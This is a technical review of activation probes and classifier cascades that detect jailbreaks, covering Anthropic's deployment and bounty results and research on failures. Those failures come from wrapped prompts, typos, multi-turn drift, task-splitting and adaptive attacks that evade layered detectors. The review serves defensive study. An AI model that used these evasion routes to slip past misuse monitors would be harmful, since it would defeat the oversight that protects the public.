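The training labels apply to whole exchanges, but the probe has to score every token. Suppose two conversations open with the same ordinary chemistry question, and then one turns to making a weapon. Their activations are identical until they diverge, so the probe must give both openings the same scores, even though one exchange is labeled "harmful" and the other "harmless".

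Ordinary training penalises the probe's errors equally at every token. If the training data contains equal numbers of harmful and harmless exchanges that share an opening, the probe minimises its penalty by giving that opening a 50% probability of harm, even though the opening is harmless in both. Because a single flag cuts off the rest of the answer, a probe that gives every chemistry question a 50% probability of harm will either interrupt many innocent users or need a threshold so high that it misses real harm.

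Cunningham and colleagues therefore weight each token's penalty by how harmful the probe thinks the text is at that point:

loss = Σ_t w_t · ℓ(y, z̄_t), where w_t = exp(z̄_t/τ) / Σ_s exp(z̄_s/τ)

Here y is the exchange's label, and ℓ is the usual penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability the probe gave to the correct label. The constant τ sets how strongly the weights concentrate on the highest scores, and the team used τ = 1. The table shows three made-up exchanges with four scores each.

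| Exchange | Smoothed scores | Label | Loss, equal weights | Loss, softmax weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turns harmful halfway, and the probe notices | −4, −4, 3, 4 | harmful | 2.03 | 0.03 |
| Harmless, with one false alarm | −4, −4, −4, 3 | harmless | 0.78 | 3.04 |
| Harmful, and the probe never notices | −4, −4, −4, −4 | harmful | 4.02 | 4.02 |

In the top row the probe behaves as it should, but equal weights penalise it heavily for scoring the opening as harmless. The softmax weights almost remove that penalty. They also make the penalty for the false alarm in the middle row about four times as large, which suits a system where one flag is enough to stop an answer. The bottom row shows that the probe is still penalised if it scores every token low, because the weights always add up to 1 and are spread across all the tokens when none stands out.

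Using either smoothing or weighting alone let fewer attacks through than using neither, and using both worked best. The combination also beat training on the highest score reached so far, a method that Sharma and colleagues had proposed for their output classifier.

### Adding a text classifier's opinion

On the same roughly 7,000 attempts, the probe did better than the smaller of the team's two text classifiers and almost as well as the larger, trained from Claude Haiku 4.5. The team had set each detector to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. But the probe flagged more harmless requests about ordinary science than the text classifiers did.

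Averaging the scores of the probe and the larger text classifier worked much better than using either alone. It also worked better than averaging the two text classifiers, which takes more compute. To find out why, the team compared how the detectors ranked the jailbreak attempts from least to most harmful. The probe's ranking agreed less with the larger text classifier's than the smaller text classifier's did, and averaging helps more when the detectors make different mistakes.

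Cunningham and colleagues measured this difference but didn't establish its cause. A plausible explanation is that both text classifiers are small LLMs with similar training, so a disguise that confuses one tends to confuse the other. Claude is a larger model and has to work out what a disguised request means to answer it, so the meaning may show up in its activations even when a small model misses it. But the probe only takes a weighted sum of those activations, which may be too crude to separate a dangerous chemistry question from a harmless one, and the text classifier can be better at making that distinction.

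The finished system runs the probe on every exchange. If the probe's score passes a threshold, the system calls the text classifier and computes

final score = 0.55 × probe + 0.45 × classifier

Both inputs are raw scores, before the sigmoid function turns them into probabilities. Suppose the system refuses when the final score is above 0. A disguised request for help with a weapon scores 3.0 on the probe but −1.0 on the classifier because of the disguise. The final score is 0.55 × 3.0 + 0.45 × (−1.0) = 1.20, so the system refuses. A student's question about a toxic chemical scores 1.0 on the probe and −4.0 on the classifier. The final score is 0.55 × 1.0 + 0.45 × (−4.0) = −1.25, so Claude answers. With the same cut-off, a system using only the probe would have refused both requests, and one using only the classifier would have answered both.

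Anthropic's cascade never refuses a request based on the probe's score alone, whereas Google's, which has two thresholds, can. This lets Anthropic make the probe very sensitive, because most of its false alarms only add some computation. But in both cascades, a request that the probe scores too low never reaches the second stage.

### A month on live traffic

Cunningham and colleagues tested the system in a shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026. The system processed live requests without affecting what users got. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the text classifier, and the system as a whole flagged 0.05% for refusal.

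In a million exchanges, the text classifier would therefore read 55,000 and the system would refuse 500. If 100 of the million were harmful and the system caught 90 of them, 18% of its refusals would be correct. That is far better than the 0.9% in the earlier example of a detector with a 1% false-positive rate, but there would still be four or five wrong refusals for each correct one. Nobody knows how many attacks there were during the trial, so it can't measure how many the system missed.

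The team compares the 0.05% with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported, which somewhat overstates the new system's improvement. The team's rebuilt version of the older design refused only 0.073% of live traffic, and the two designs in between refused less than the new one, at 0.038% and 0.036%.

The saving in computation is much clearer. The new system uses 3.5% as much as the rebuilt older one. If the rebuilt system increased the computation needed to run Claude by about as much as Sharma and colleagues' version did, the new one would increase it by a little under 1%.

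### One serious jailbreak in 198,000 attempts

To test robustness, Anthropic offered red-teamers up to $35,000 to extract answers to eight questions about weapons. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail of one from a model without safeguards. The team called an attack a high-risk vulnerability if it worked on more than five of the eight questions, and looked separately for universal jailbreaks, defined as attacks that work on all eight.

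Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours and about 198,000 attempts on the new system. They found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours of work, and no universal jailbreak. The table compares these results with those for the other three systems. The intervals in the fifth column were calculated from the paper's counts and are not reported in the paper.

| System | Computation (older system = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities / attempts | Rate per thousand attempts | 95% interval for the rate | Live traffic refused |
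|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 / 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.0100–0.0320 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 / 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.0011–0.0320 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two text classifiers | 27.8 | 5 / 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.0029–0.0205 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and text classifier | 3.5 | 1 / 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.0001–0.0281 | 0.050% |

Cunningham and colleagues call the last system the most robust of the four. It has the lowest vulnerability rate, but that rate is based on a single event, which is very weak evidence. If vulnerabilities are found independently and at a constant average rate, the number found follows a Poisson distribution. When the expected number is λ, the probability of finding none is e^(−λ), and the probability of finding at most one is e^(−λ)(1 + λ).

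The 95% interval excludes values of λ that make the observed count too unlikely. If λ were below 0.025, the chance of finding at least one vulnerability would be less than 2.5%. If λ were above 5.57, the chance of finding one or fewer would be less than 2.5%. Dividing both limits by 198 thousand attempts gives a range of about 0.0001 to 0.028 vulnerabilities per thousand attempts, which includes the measured rates of all three other systems.

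If the new system were as easy to break as the two-classifier cascade, a test of this size would still find at most one vulnerability about 48% of the time, and about 12% of the time if it were as weak as the oldest system. The real uncertainty is larger because the systems protected different Claude models, the team changed the bounties and half of the questions between tests, and attempts by the same person aren't independent.

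The counts are stronger evidence for judging prompts and answers together. The three systems that do so had a combined eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, less than half the rate of the system that doesn't. The probe probably cut the safeguards' compute to about an eighth of the cascade's, with no visible loss of robustness.

A universal jailbreak may exist even if a bounty programme doesn't find one. Red-teamers in the programme found none for the two-classifier cascade either. Cunningham and colleagues add in a footnote that experts outside the programme did find some, with a lot of effort and automated tools, but report no comparable expert attack on the version with the probe.

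### Probes in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on June 9, 2026. It is the same model as Claude Mythos 5, which only vetted partners could use, but with added safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models describes a probe that screens all of Fable 5's traffic for harmful cyber use. The probe passes suspicious traffic to a trained LLM classifier, and the two together determine whether to block it. Anthropic trained this system mostly on long tasks in which Claude works as an agent, because such tasks would make large-scale abuse possible.

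On most interfaces, a blocked request goes to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's apps notify the user of the switch, even when the user is an attacker.

On ExploitBench, which tests how far a model can get in turning software flaws into working attacks, the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 sessions. The flag came after 27 turns on average, so Fable 5 had usually done some work before the system stopped it.

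Anthropic also built an automated attacker that could see when it was blocked, go back and try another approach. It got Fable 5 to complete 5% of a set of short cyber tasks, compared with 57% for Opus 4.8 and 73% for Opus 4.7 with their usual safeguards. This is a harder test than Google's, where the attacker made a single attempt without seeing whether the probe flagged it. A public bounty contest drew roughly 100,000 attempts and produced two jailbreaks, each for a single task. But its participants attacked Opus 4.8 protected by a separately trained probe, and they didn't have the access needed to automate their attacks.

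The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had more success. Within a few hours, its testers found a jailbreak that got Fable 5 to answer single questions about cyberattacks. About two days later, they had extended it to some multi-step tasks, but they couldn't yet get the model to finish long ones reliably. The institute described these as interim results from a short test.

### The suspension of June 2026

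Three days after the release, the US government barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reported that the Trump administration feared hostile actors could jailbreak the models. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone. The government lifted the ban on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by researchers at Amazon, who had got Fable 5 to point out several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found that weaker models could do the same, and that even the small Claude Haiku 4.5 could write that code. Anthropic had an interest in playing the incident down, but anyone with access to those models could check this claim.

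The public record doesn't show whether the probe was at fault. If Fable 5 worked as its system card describes, the probe screened the Amazon researchers' requests, since it screens everything. It may have scored them too low to pass on, or it may have passed them on and the combined score was too low to trigger a block. Anthropic doesn't specify which in its statements about the suspension. It mentions only "classifiers", which could mean either stage. The fix was an "improved safety classifier" that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags harmless coding and debugging more often.

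Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* describes the technique used in the incident as essentially asking the model to read a codebase and fix its flaws. A maintainer and an intruder would make nearly the same request, so Anthropic could only choose whether to refuse both or help both. The incident may therefore not have been a detection failure in the usual sense. At launch, Anthropic had deliberately set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, and the improved classifier blocked even more of them.

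Anthropic partly reversed course in September 2026. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes the same combination of probe and LLM classifier, but the new model is allowed to look for vulnerabilities in source code for any user. It is still not allowed to do so in compiled programs, where the person asking is more likely to be an attacker without access to the source. Much of what Amazon reported would therefore no longer count as a bypass, though the exploit code might. Anthropic also reports that Fable 5.1 blocks much less defensive coding than Fable 5 did and resists Anthropic's automated attacker about as well. Fable 5.2, released in November, is again open to all users, with strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

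Trajectory Labs, a company that Anthropic hired to attack Fable 5.1, spent about 74 hours on it without getting a complete working exploit from the model alone. It reported 11 possible breaks. In ten of them, the testers divided a forbidden task into smaller requests, each defensive or educational and allowed under Anthropic's policy. A classifier that applied the policy perfectly to each request would have allowed all of these requests.

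## Probes that miss a harmful request wrapped in other text

Google's and Anthropic's probes score every token. A simpler design reads only the vector of the prompt's last token, which can in principle reflect everything before it. Khatri and colleagues used this design but excluded the disguised prompts from their test. *Before the Last Token* (Doda, 2026) tested such probes on the same harmful requests with and without a disguise. In the worst case, a probe missed more than a third of the disguised requests.

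The probes follow the design of SafeSwitch, a safety system in which a probe controls whether a second component makes the model refuse. The probe compresses the last token's vector into 64 numbers and classifies the prompt from those. Doda took the published SafeSwitch probe for Llama-3.1-8B and trained equivalents for Mistral-7B and OLMo3-7B. All three learned only from plain harmful and harmless prompts.

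The test requests came from SorryBench, a collection of harmful requests, and were not in the probes' training data. Doda put them into jailbreak templates from another collection, HarmBench. These templates surround a request with role play, obfuscation or other framing. This produced 900 wrapped prompts. To measure false alarms, Doda used XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process.

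| Result | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests caught | 95.0% | 94.6% | 95.0% |
| Wrapped requests caught | 72.2% | 86.9% | 63.6% |
| Harmless XSTest questions flagged | 23.0% | 32.5% | 36.0% |

The probes caught at least 96% of the plain requests in two other collections, so unfamiliar requests alone don't explain the drop. A lower threshold would catch more wrapped requests, but the probes already flag between 23% and 36% of the XSTest questions. SafeSwitch can't correct a miss, because its refusal component runs only on prompts that the probe flags.

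### What moves in the activations

Doda first checked whether 64 numbers were too few. Widening the probe to 1,024 raised the share of wrapped requests caught from 72.2% to 78.0% on Llama and from 86.9% to 87.6% on Mistral, but lowered it from 63.6% to 55.7% on OLMo3.

The next step was to measure how much of a given change in the activations the probe can register at all. A probe with 64 internal numbers responds to at most 64 independent directions in a space of thousands. For a direction d, Doda computed

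E(d) = ‖Πd‖² / ‖d‖²,

where Πd is the part of d that lies within the directions the probe uses. If a probe used only the first of three numbers, for example, then E would be 1/9 for the direction (1, 2, 2), because the squared length is 1 + 4 + 4 = 9 and the probe registers only the 1.

E was between 9.0% and 12.6%, depending on the model, for the direction from the average harmless training prompt to the average harmful one. It was between 2.4% and 3.5% for the direction from the average harmless prompt to the average *missed* jailbreak. Llama's vectors have 4,096 entries, so 64 directions would capture about 1.6% of a random direction. The probe therefore detects only slightly more of what distinguishes the missed jailbreaks than it would by chance. Doda's explanation is that the wrapper shifts the last token's vector away from the contrast the probe learned from plain prompts, and that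 the probe catches a jailbreak only when enough of that contrast remains.

This is probably right, but the geometry is weaker evidence for it than it appears, because Doda used the probe's own score to sort the jailbreaks into caught and missed. Missed jailbreaks are by definition the ones the probe scores as harmless, so whatever distinguishes them from harmless prompts has to lie mostly outside what the probe measures.

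Doda also ran the same probes on every token of the prompt. Among the missed jailbreaks, Doda could locate the original request word for word in 87 of 250 cases for Llama, 65 of 118 for Mistral and 127 of 328 for OLMo3. In all of these cases, the probe scored the request itself as harmful, but the score fell by the end of the prompt. On Llama, the average fell from 0.998 at the request to 0.174 at the last token. A plausible reason is that the last token's vector is mainly used to predict how the answer begins, which depends on the role or format specified in the wrapper as well as on the request.

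Taking the highest score anywhere in the prompt flagged 100% of the jailbreaks, but also 100% of the XSTest questions, whose highest scores averaged 0.998 on Llama. So a high score in the middle of a prompt is by itself very weak evidence of a harmful request, including in the missed jailbreaks. The probe learned from last tokens, and there is no particular reason to trust its scores on other tokens.

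### Modelling the whole sequence

Doda's remedy uses the order of the vectors. It first compresses each token's vector to 64 numbers with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions along which the training data vary most. It then fits two hidden Markov models, one to harmful prompts and one to harmless ones. A hidden Markov model treats a sequence as the output of a process that switches between a few unobserved states (two, in this case), each with its own typical vectors. The score for a user's prompt of T tokens is

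s = (1/T) [log p_harmful(z₁, …, z_T) − log p_harmless(z₁, …, z_T)].

If a ten-token prompt has a log-probability of −520 under the harmful model and −540 under the harmless one, its score is +2. Dividing by T keeps long prompts from getting extreme scores just because they are long.

Doda fitted the models and chose the threshold on the plain training prompts, without using any jailbreaks. The method caught 98.1% of the wrapped requests on Llama and 97.0% on each of the other two models, including 652 of the 696 that the last-token probes had missed. It also flagged fewer XSTest questions: 9.5% on Llama, 15.0% on Mistral and 6.0% on OLMo3.

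These are large gains for such a simple model, but Doda reports no results for harmless requests inside the same jailbreak templates. The XSTest questions have no wrapper, so the sequence model may be reacting partly to the wrapper. That would be acceptable for some purposes, since few people put an innocent question into a jailbreak template, but it could flag novelists and game designers who write role play. Doda calls the method a diagnostic, not a finished detector, and leaves attackers who adapt to it for future work.

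### Attack types and data the probe has not met

Probes do much worse on kinds of input that were absent from their training data, and wrappers are one example. In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025) collected 10,800 jailbreak attempts by applying 35 attack methods to 300 harmful prompts (the total presumably includes the 300 unmodified prompts). They trained probes on the last token's activations in five open models. On attack types seen in training, the probes' accuracy was at least 70% for every model and above 80% for three of them.

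Kirch and colleagues left each of the ten most successful attacks out of the probes' training data in turn, and tested the probes on the omitted attack. For four of the models, average accuracy on the omitted attacks was between 41% and 64%, depending on the model and the type of probe, and accuracy on some attacks was worse than guessing. The average was higher only for Ministral-8B, at 74% to 79%. Kirch and colleagues describe that model as lacking explicit safety training.

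Unlike Doda's probes, theirs predicted whether a jailbreak would succeed, and every prompt in the data had a harmful purpose. The result is good evidence that different attacks work through different features of the prompt, so a probe can't detect working jailbreaks from one general sign. It is only indirect evidence about probes that detect harmful content, which may stay recognisable however the attack works.

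*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) tests this more directly. Fomin, who works at the AI security company Zenity, combined 18 public datasets containing about 105,000 harmless prompts, harmful requests, jailbreaks and prompt injections. He trained a classifier on 17 of the datasets, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for each dataset in turn. Researchers usually test a classifier on examples set aside from each dataset, rather than on an entirely new dataset.

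| Model | AUROC, examples set aside | AUROC, whole dataset left out |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

Results varied widely between datasets, which the averages don't show. With Llama, the probe caught 98.9% of the attacks in InjecAgent, a set of injections hidden in the output of an agent's tools, but only 42.8% of the harmful requests in HarmBench. It also flagged 17.4% of the ordinary business e-mails from Enron. With the smallest Qwen model, the same procedure caught none of the InjecAgent attacks.

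Fomin traces part of the problem to how researchers build such benchmarks. Eleven of the datasets are entirely harmful or entirely harmless, so a probe can get the right answer by recognising the dataset, for instance from e-mail formatting. A classifier trained to name the dataset from Llama's activations was right 89.1% of the time. Removing the 16 directions that best identified the dataset lowered performance by an average of 1.75 points, because those directions also carry some information about harm. None of the seven standard fixes Fomin tried improved performance by more than 0.7 points.

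Reading activations can still be worthwhile under this harder test. With similar false-positive rates, the probe caught 59.5% of jailbreaks, while Llama Guard caught 28.9%. For injections hidden in documents and similar material, the probe caught 53.1% and Llama Guard 27.4%. Llama Guard was far better at plain harmful requests, catching 97.4% compared with the probe's 64.7%. Fomin warns that these results don't measure resistance to attackers who adapt.

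### Typos

Even a misspelling can affect a probe that depends on one vector. *Latent Undertow* (David, Fomin and LeVi, 2026) measured how far small typing errors turn a model's activation vectors. A single wrong letter turned the vector at the misspelled token by 43° to 56° on average across three models. Some change is inevitable there, since a different letter makes a different token. A last-token probe is affected only by the change that reaches the end of the prompt, and the effect fades to under 15% of its original size after about ten tokens. In Llama-3.1-8B, a typo ten tokens before the end turned the last vector by 4.7°, while changing the final punctuation mark turned it by up to 26.4°. For comparison, two unrelated prompts differ by 34.6°.

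David and colleagues made an average of 3.3 small changes to each prompt, such as typos and wrong capitals, mostly near the end. At a 1% false-positive rate, these changes reduced the last-token probe's recall from 97.4% to 85.4%. AUROC fell only from 0.998 to 0.993, so it would not have revealed the loss on its own.

The alterations affected the model less than the probe. Zenity Labs' *Your Model Reads Through Typos. Your Probe Doesn't* reports that an LLM judge found the intent was preserved in 94.6% of the pairs of clean and altered prompts, but the model's responses to lightly altered prompts were equivalent to its responses to the clean ones in only 76.6% of cases.

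The researchers then compared five probe designs, several of them from Google's study. They used the same light changes and also a much harsher test with a typo in every second word:

| Probe | Recall lost, a few changes near the end | Recall lost, typos throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Last token only | 12.0 points | 6.9 points |
| Mean of last 16 tokens | 0.9 | 4.5 |
| Small network, averaged over all tokens | 0.3 | 16.8 |
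| Attention over all tokens | 0.5 | 3.8 |
| MultiMax over all tokens | 0.5 | 3.9 |

Reading more tokens almost eliminates the problem when the errors are in one place. If they are spread throughout the text, there is no clean text to offset them in a plain average, but attention and MultiMax can give more weight to the tokens that still carry a signal.

A team that wants to keep a last-token probe can also train it on prompts with typos, which brought recall on those prompts back up to 93.8%, according to Zenity Labs. A better method is to add the same 30-token sentence after every user message, read the probe at the end of that sentence, and discard the sentence before the model answers. Servers store the intermediate results for text the model has already processed, so the model can continue from the user's message as if nothing had followed it. The effect of a typo has mostly faded by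 the end of the added sentence, and recall was 99.3% on clean prompts and 98.7% on prompts with typos. This method might also help with wrapped requests, but the published tests cover only typos.

### Evidence from several tokens

Of the repairs that follow, only a detector that combines layers has results that still stand against an attacker who knew how it worked.

He, Sel and colleagues (2026), in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, tackled the failure that Doda met when taking the highest score in a prompt, which is that a few alarming words can outweigh a harmless context. The team, which includes Anthropic researchers, started from the training method that Anthropic uses for Claude, with its averages over 16 tokens. In place of weights that favour the highest scores, they average the K highest windows:

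z = (1/K) Σ z̄_t, summed over the K windows with the highest z̄_t, with K = 8.

Harmless training exchanges also incur a penalty when their window scores vary a lot:

penalty = Σ_t p_t (z̄_t − μ)² / Σ_t p_t, where p_t = σ(z̄_t/2)

and μ is the average window score with the same weights p_t. The penalty teaches the probe not to produce isolated peaks in harmless text. The team left harmful exchanges out of it because real harm can be concentrated in separate places.

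A single high-scoring token can satisfy the requirement for eight windows, because a new window starts at every token. If one token scores 160 and all the others score 0, the sixteen windows that contain it each average 10, and so do the top eight. The penalty further discourages such peaks.

He and colleagues report that recall at a 1% false-positive rate rose by 35.55% relative to strong earlier probes that also score text as it arrives. The gain on chemistry was modest. On Llama, a version of AUROC that gives more weight to low false-positive rates rose from 78.9% with Anthropic's method to 81.7% with theirs, with a standard deviation of about 2.6 points between runs. The gains on Qwen3 and Gemma 2 were between 1.7 and 2.8 points, with less variation.

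One of their experiments shows that a probe can work on disguised text when the model understands the disguise. They tested Llama on text in five ciphers. Before Llama had learned the ciphers, the probe's AUROC was about 60%, because a model's activations contain little about the meaning of a message it can't read. After they fine-tuned Llama to decode the ciphers, the same probe, without retraining, reached 98.85%, close to its 99.90% on plain text.

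The attackers in these tests did not know about the probe. He and colleagues say that an attacker who knew about it might dilute the signal with harmless text or spread it out. The probe still raises false alarms in long professional conversations full of technical terms.

### Reading the response

A model that complies with a wrapped request usually has to produce the harmful content, and its answer may not be wrapped. A probe that missed the request may still detect that content by reading the activations behind each new token. Anthropic's probes and those of He and colleagues both work this way.

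Mitra (2026), in *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot*, applied the idea to prefilling, an attack in which someone supplies the opening words of the model's answer. The proposed probe averages the activations of the first five generated tokens and stops the answer if they look like compliance with a harmful request. But in November 2026, Mitra added a notice that errors in the evaluation code had left the empirical results unsupported, both for the weakness the probe was meant to fix and for the probe itself, including a test with attacks designed to get past it.

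The notice does not affect a theoretical argument about defences that act only when the activations at one layer look unlike those of harmless text. Almost by definition, an attack whose activations look harmless at that layer will get past any such defence. Whether prefilling produces such activations is an empirical question, and the faulty experiments no longer provide evidence on it.

### Combining layers

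Doda's probes each read one layer. Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition*, found that a disguise can hide a harmful request at some layers but leave it detectable at others. In Llama-3.1-8B, text placed before the request had little effect on detection in the early layers but a large effect in the deeper layers. Text placed after the request impaired detection most in the middle layers.

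Their detector, Sentinel, still reads only the last token, but at several layers. To choose the layers, the team trains a small probe on each one, keeps those whose probes work well, and records how strongly each remaining probe responds to different kinds of disguise. They then go through the layers from best to worst, adding a layer only if its pattern of responses differs enough from those of the layers already chosen. For Llama-3.1-8B, this selected layers 1, 6, 9, 11 and 20. A small network trained on the combined vectors from these layers makes the final decision.

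Sentinel's recall was 91.2% on a benchmark of 5,000 jailbreaks, compared with 71.8% for the next best method that reads activations. But the benchmark contains only attacks, so a detector that flagged everything would score 100%. On a mixed set of harmful and harmless text, Sentinel's AUROC was between 0.60 and 0.78 depending on the model, below the 0.84 of a public text classifier for explicit content. This may be because Sentinel was trained only on 1,000 descriptions of explicit images and 1,000 descriptions of ordinary scenes at home.

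For the adaptive test, Liu and colleagues assumed an attacker with full access and used an automated search to alter each harmful prompt so that the detector's score fell. The search succeeded every time against a version of Sentinel that read a single layer, taking 13.1 steps on average. Its success rate against the full version rose from 17% to at most 58% in up to 500 steps. Changes that lowered the score at one layer often raised it at another.

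So combining layers makes evasion much harder, but an attacker with full access still got past the detector more than half the time. This is hard to reconcile with the abstract's figure of over 94% detection accuracy for Sentinel under adversarial attack. That figure presumably comes from disguises not optimised against Sentinel, although the paper's list of contributions links it to adaptive attacks. Liu and colleagues also describe an "enhanced" attack that always failed, but it had to keep the activations close to those of a prompt that the model refuses. A real attacker has no reason to accept this extra condition, so the failure isn't evidence of additional robustness.

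### Rules over many small detectors

Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026), in *GAVEL*, gave up on a single score for harm. Their system has 23 small detectors for what they call cognitive elements, such as making a threat, discussing tax, or telling somebody to click on something. Rules then combine the elements. The rule for phishing, for example, is

create content AND (tell the user to click OR tell the user to provide something OR personal information).

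The team had GPT-4.1 write 300 short examples for each element, asked the monitored model to revise each example while thinking about the element, and recorded its activations as it wrote. They then trained a small network on these recordings to recognise all 23 elements. The network checks the activations behind each token the model generates, and an element counts as present if it appears anywhere in the conversation, so harmless text around a scam can't dilute the evidence of it. An operator can also change a rule without retraining anything.

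GAVEL had an average AUROC of 0.99 on nine kinds of misuse with Mistral-7B and flagged at most 2% of harmless conversations on related subjects. A classifier trained on the activations for each kind of misuse as a whole reached 0.97, but flagged 35% of the harmless conversations related to phishing. All of GAVEL's training examples were in English, but it also worked on Spanish and Mandarin conversations, with recall between 86% and 98% in the four categories tested.

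These results probably overstate GAVEL's performance, because GPT-4.1 wrote both the test conversations and the training examples. GAVEL falsely flagged 8.8% of ordinary conversations from UltraChat, a public dataset. One likely reason is that each element has many chances to appear by accident in a long conversation. Some of the rules are also very broad. The election propaganda rule requires only that the model create content and that the subject be electoral politics, so as written it would cover a pupil's essay on voting systems.

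Rozenfeld and colleagues tried three disguises: surrounding the harmful content with harmless chatter, planting instructions aimed at an LLM monitor, and having an LLM rewrite the conversation to be less conspicuous. With the added chatter, GAVEL's recall stayed above 85% in every category, while GPT-4, reading the same conversations as text, caught only 12% of those that encouraged delusions and 15% of those on elections. But all three disguises target a monitor that reads text. The team left to future work a test of an attacker who tries to get the harmful result without triggering the elements in a rule. They expect this to be hard, since a scam, for example, depends on elements such as threats and requests for money.

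## Following a conversation's drift through its activations

An attacker can also disguise a harmful request over several messages. One such attack, called Crescendo, opens with harmless questions and gradually steers the conversation so that the harmful request seems to follow naturally from the model's own answers. Google's selected probe missed about a quarter of the multi-turn attacks on Gemini.

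Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025), in *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, found one reason a probe applied at a single moment can miss these attacks. They trained probes on Llama-3-8B to classify an answer's tokens as harmful or harmless, with 99.7% accuracy on single-turn examples. They then took the final answers from five successful Crescendo attacks and varied how much of the earlier conversation they gave the model. The probes generally classified fewer of the same answer's tokens as harmful when the model had more of the conversation.

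*Latent Adversarial Detection* (Kulkarni, 2026) tries to use this kind of movement as evidence. The idea is that an attacker who builds trust, changes direction and then escalates will move the model's activations further than an ordinary user does. Kulkarni calls this movement "adversarial restlessness" and measures it from one user message to the next. The measurement restarts with each conversation, so it can't detect harm that an attacker splits across separate conversations.

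### Labelling each turn

Kulkarni's training data has three labels for turns. A benign turn is ordinary conversation, a pivoting turn steers towards something harmful without asking for it, and an adversarial turn makes the harmful request openly or complies with it. The pivoting label is meant to teach the probe to raise an alarm before the open request.

The LLM Qwen3-235B wrote 1,125 conversations for training and 797 for testing. For each attack, Kulkarni's prompt specified one of six techniques (such as building trust, or splitting a harmful plan into fragments), the number of turns of each type, and a subject such as cloud infrastructure. Qwen labelled the turns as it wrote them. The harmless conversations deliberately cover the same subjects as the attacks. In one, a consultant discusses how to secure smart-home devices.

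To check the labels, Kulkarni had three other LLMs relabel the turns in 50 conversations without seeing the original labels. Their agreement with Qwen was between 0.66 and 0.69 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so the labels are reasonably good. But the three LLMs identified 65% to 86% of the pivoting turns from the text alone, so a strong LLM can evidently detect much of the steering without access to activations.

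### Five measures of movement

At each user message, the system runs the whole conversation so far through the model and takes the last token's vector from one layer near the middle. If v_t is the vector at user message t, the five features are:

- drift, ‖v_t − v_{t−1}‖, the straight-line distance from the previous vector;
- cosine similarity, which compares the directions of the two vectors and ignores their lengths;
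- cumulative drift, C_t, the sum of all the drifts so far;
- acceleration, the latest drift minus the one before;
- mean drift, C_t / (t − 1).

If the vector moves from (1, 2) to (4, 6), for instance, the drift is √(3² + 4²) = 5.

The probe combines these five numbers with the vector itself, which has 5,120 entries in Qwen 2.5 32B. It estimates the probability that the turn is adversarial using XGBoost, which here adds up the outputs of 300 small decision trees. The system flags the conversation if the probability exceeds 0.5 at any user message.

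The table follows an invented conversation about burglar alarms, with made-up numbers and without the cosine similarity.

| Subject of the user's message | Label | Drift | Cumulative drift | Mean drift | Acceleration | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Types of alarm for a small warehouse | benign | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.02 |
| 2. How motion sensors work | benign | 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 2 | 0.04 |
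| 3. What causes false alarms | benign | 3 | 5 | 2.5 | 1 | 0.09 |
| 4. Which movements the sensors miss | pivoting | 6 | 11 | 3.7 | 3 | 0.62 |
| 5. Getting in at night undetected | adversarial | 7 | 18 | 4.5 | 1 | 0.93 |

The probe flags the fourth message, one message before the explicit request. An alarm installer might well ask the same four questions, and the flag would then be a false positive.

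In Kulkarni's main test, the probes flagged only 22% to 26% of the synthetic attacks before the first adversarial turn. On another 329 conversations, which averaged 6.7 pivoting turns instead of 1.9, the share rose to between 66% and 83%. Those conversations were also longer, and cumulative drift grows with every message, so length may account for some of the improvement.

### Results on synthetic and real conversations

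On the synthetic test conversations, a probe that read only Gemma 3 27B's vectors detected 76.2% of attacks. Adding the five features raised this to 93.8%, with false alarms on 3.5% of harmless conversations. Kulkarni got similar results with three other open models, but each model needed its own probe. Probes that used only the five features had an average F1 score of about 50% when Kulkarni applied them to a different model.

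Labelling each turn separately greatly reduced false positives. When Kulkarni instead labelled every turn of an attack "adversarial", the probes flagged 50% to 59% of harmless conversations, compared with 0.5% to 2% with separate labels. Anthropic solved the same problem with harmless openings by weighting tokens during training. The experiment supports labelling individual turns, but doesn't show that the separate pivoting label helps.

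Probes trained only on synthetic data raised false alarms on 99.1% of the harmless conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of real chats with LLMs. Kulkarni therefore added 1,200 LMSYS conversations to the training data, along with 300 from SafeDialBench, a benchmark that consists entirely of attacks. The best of the resulting probes, for Qwen 2.5 32B, detected 89.4% of attacks in a mixed test set. Kulkarni reports a false-positive rate of 2.4%, but the paper's figures for the separate sources imply about 4.6%. The rate was 5.4% on LMSYS conversations, which made up 634 of the 834 harmless test conversations.

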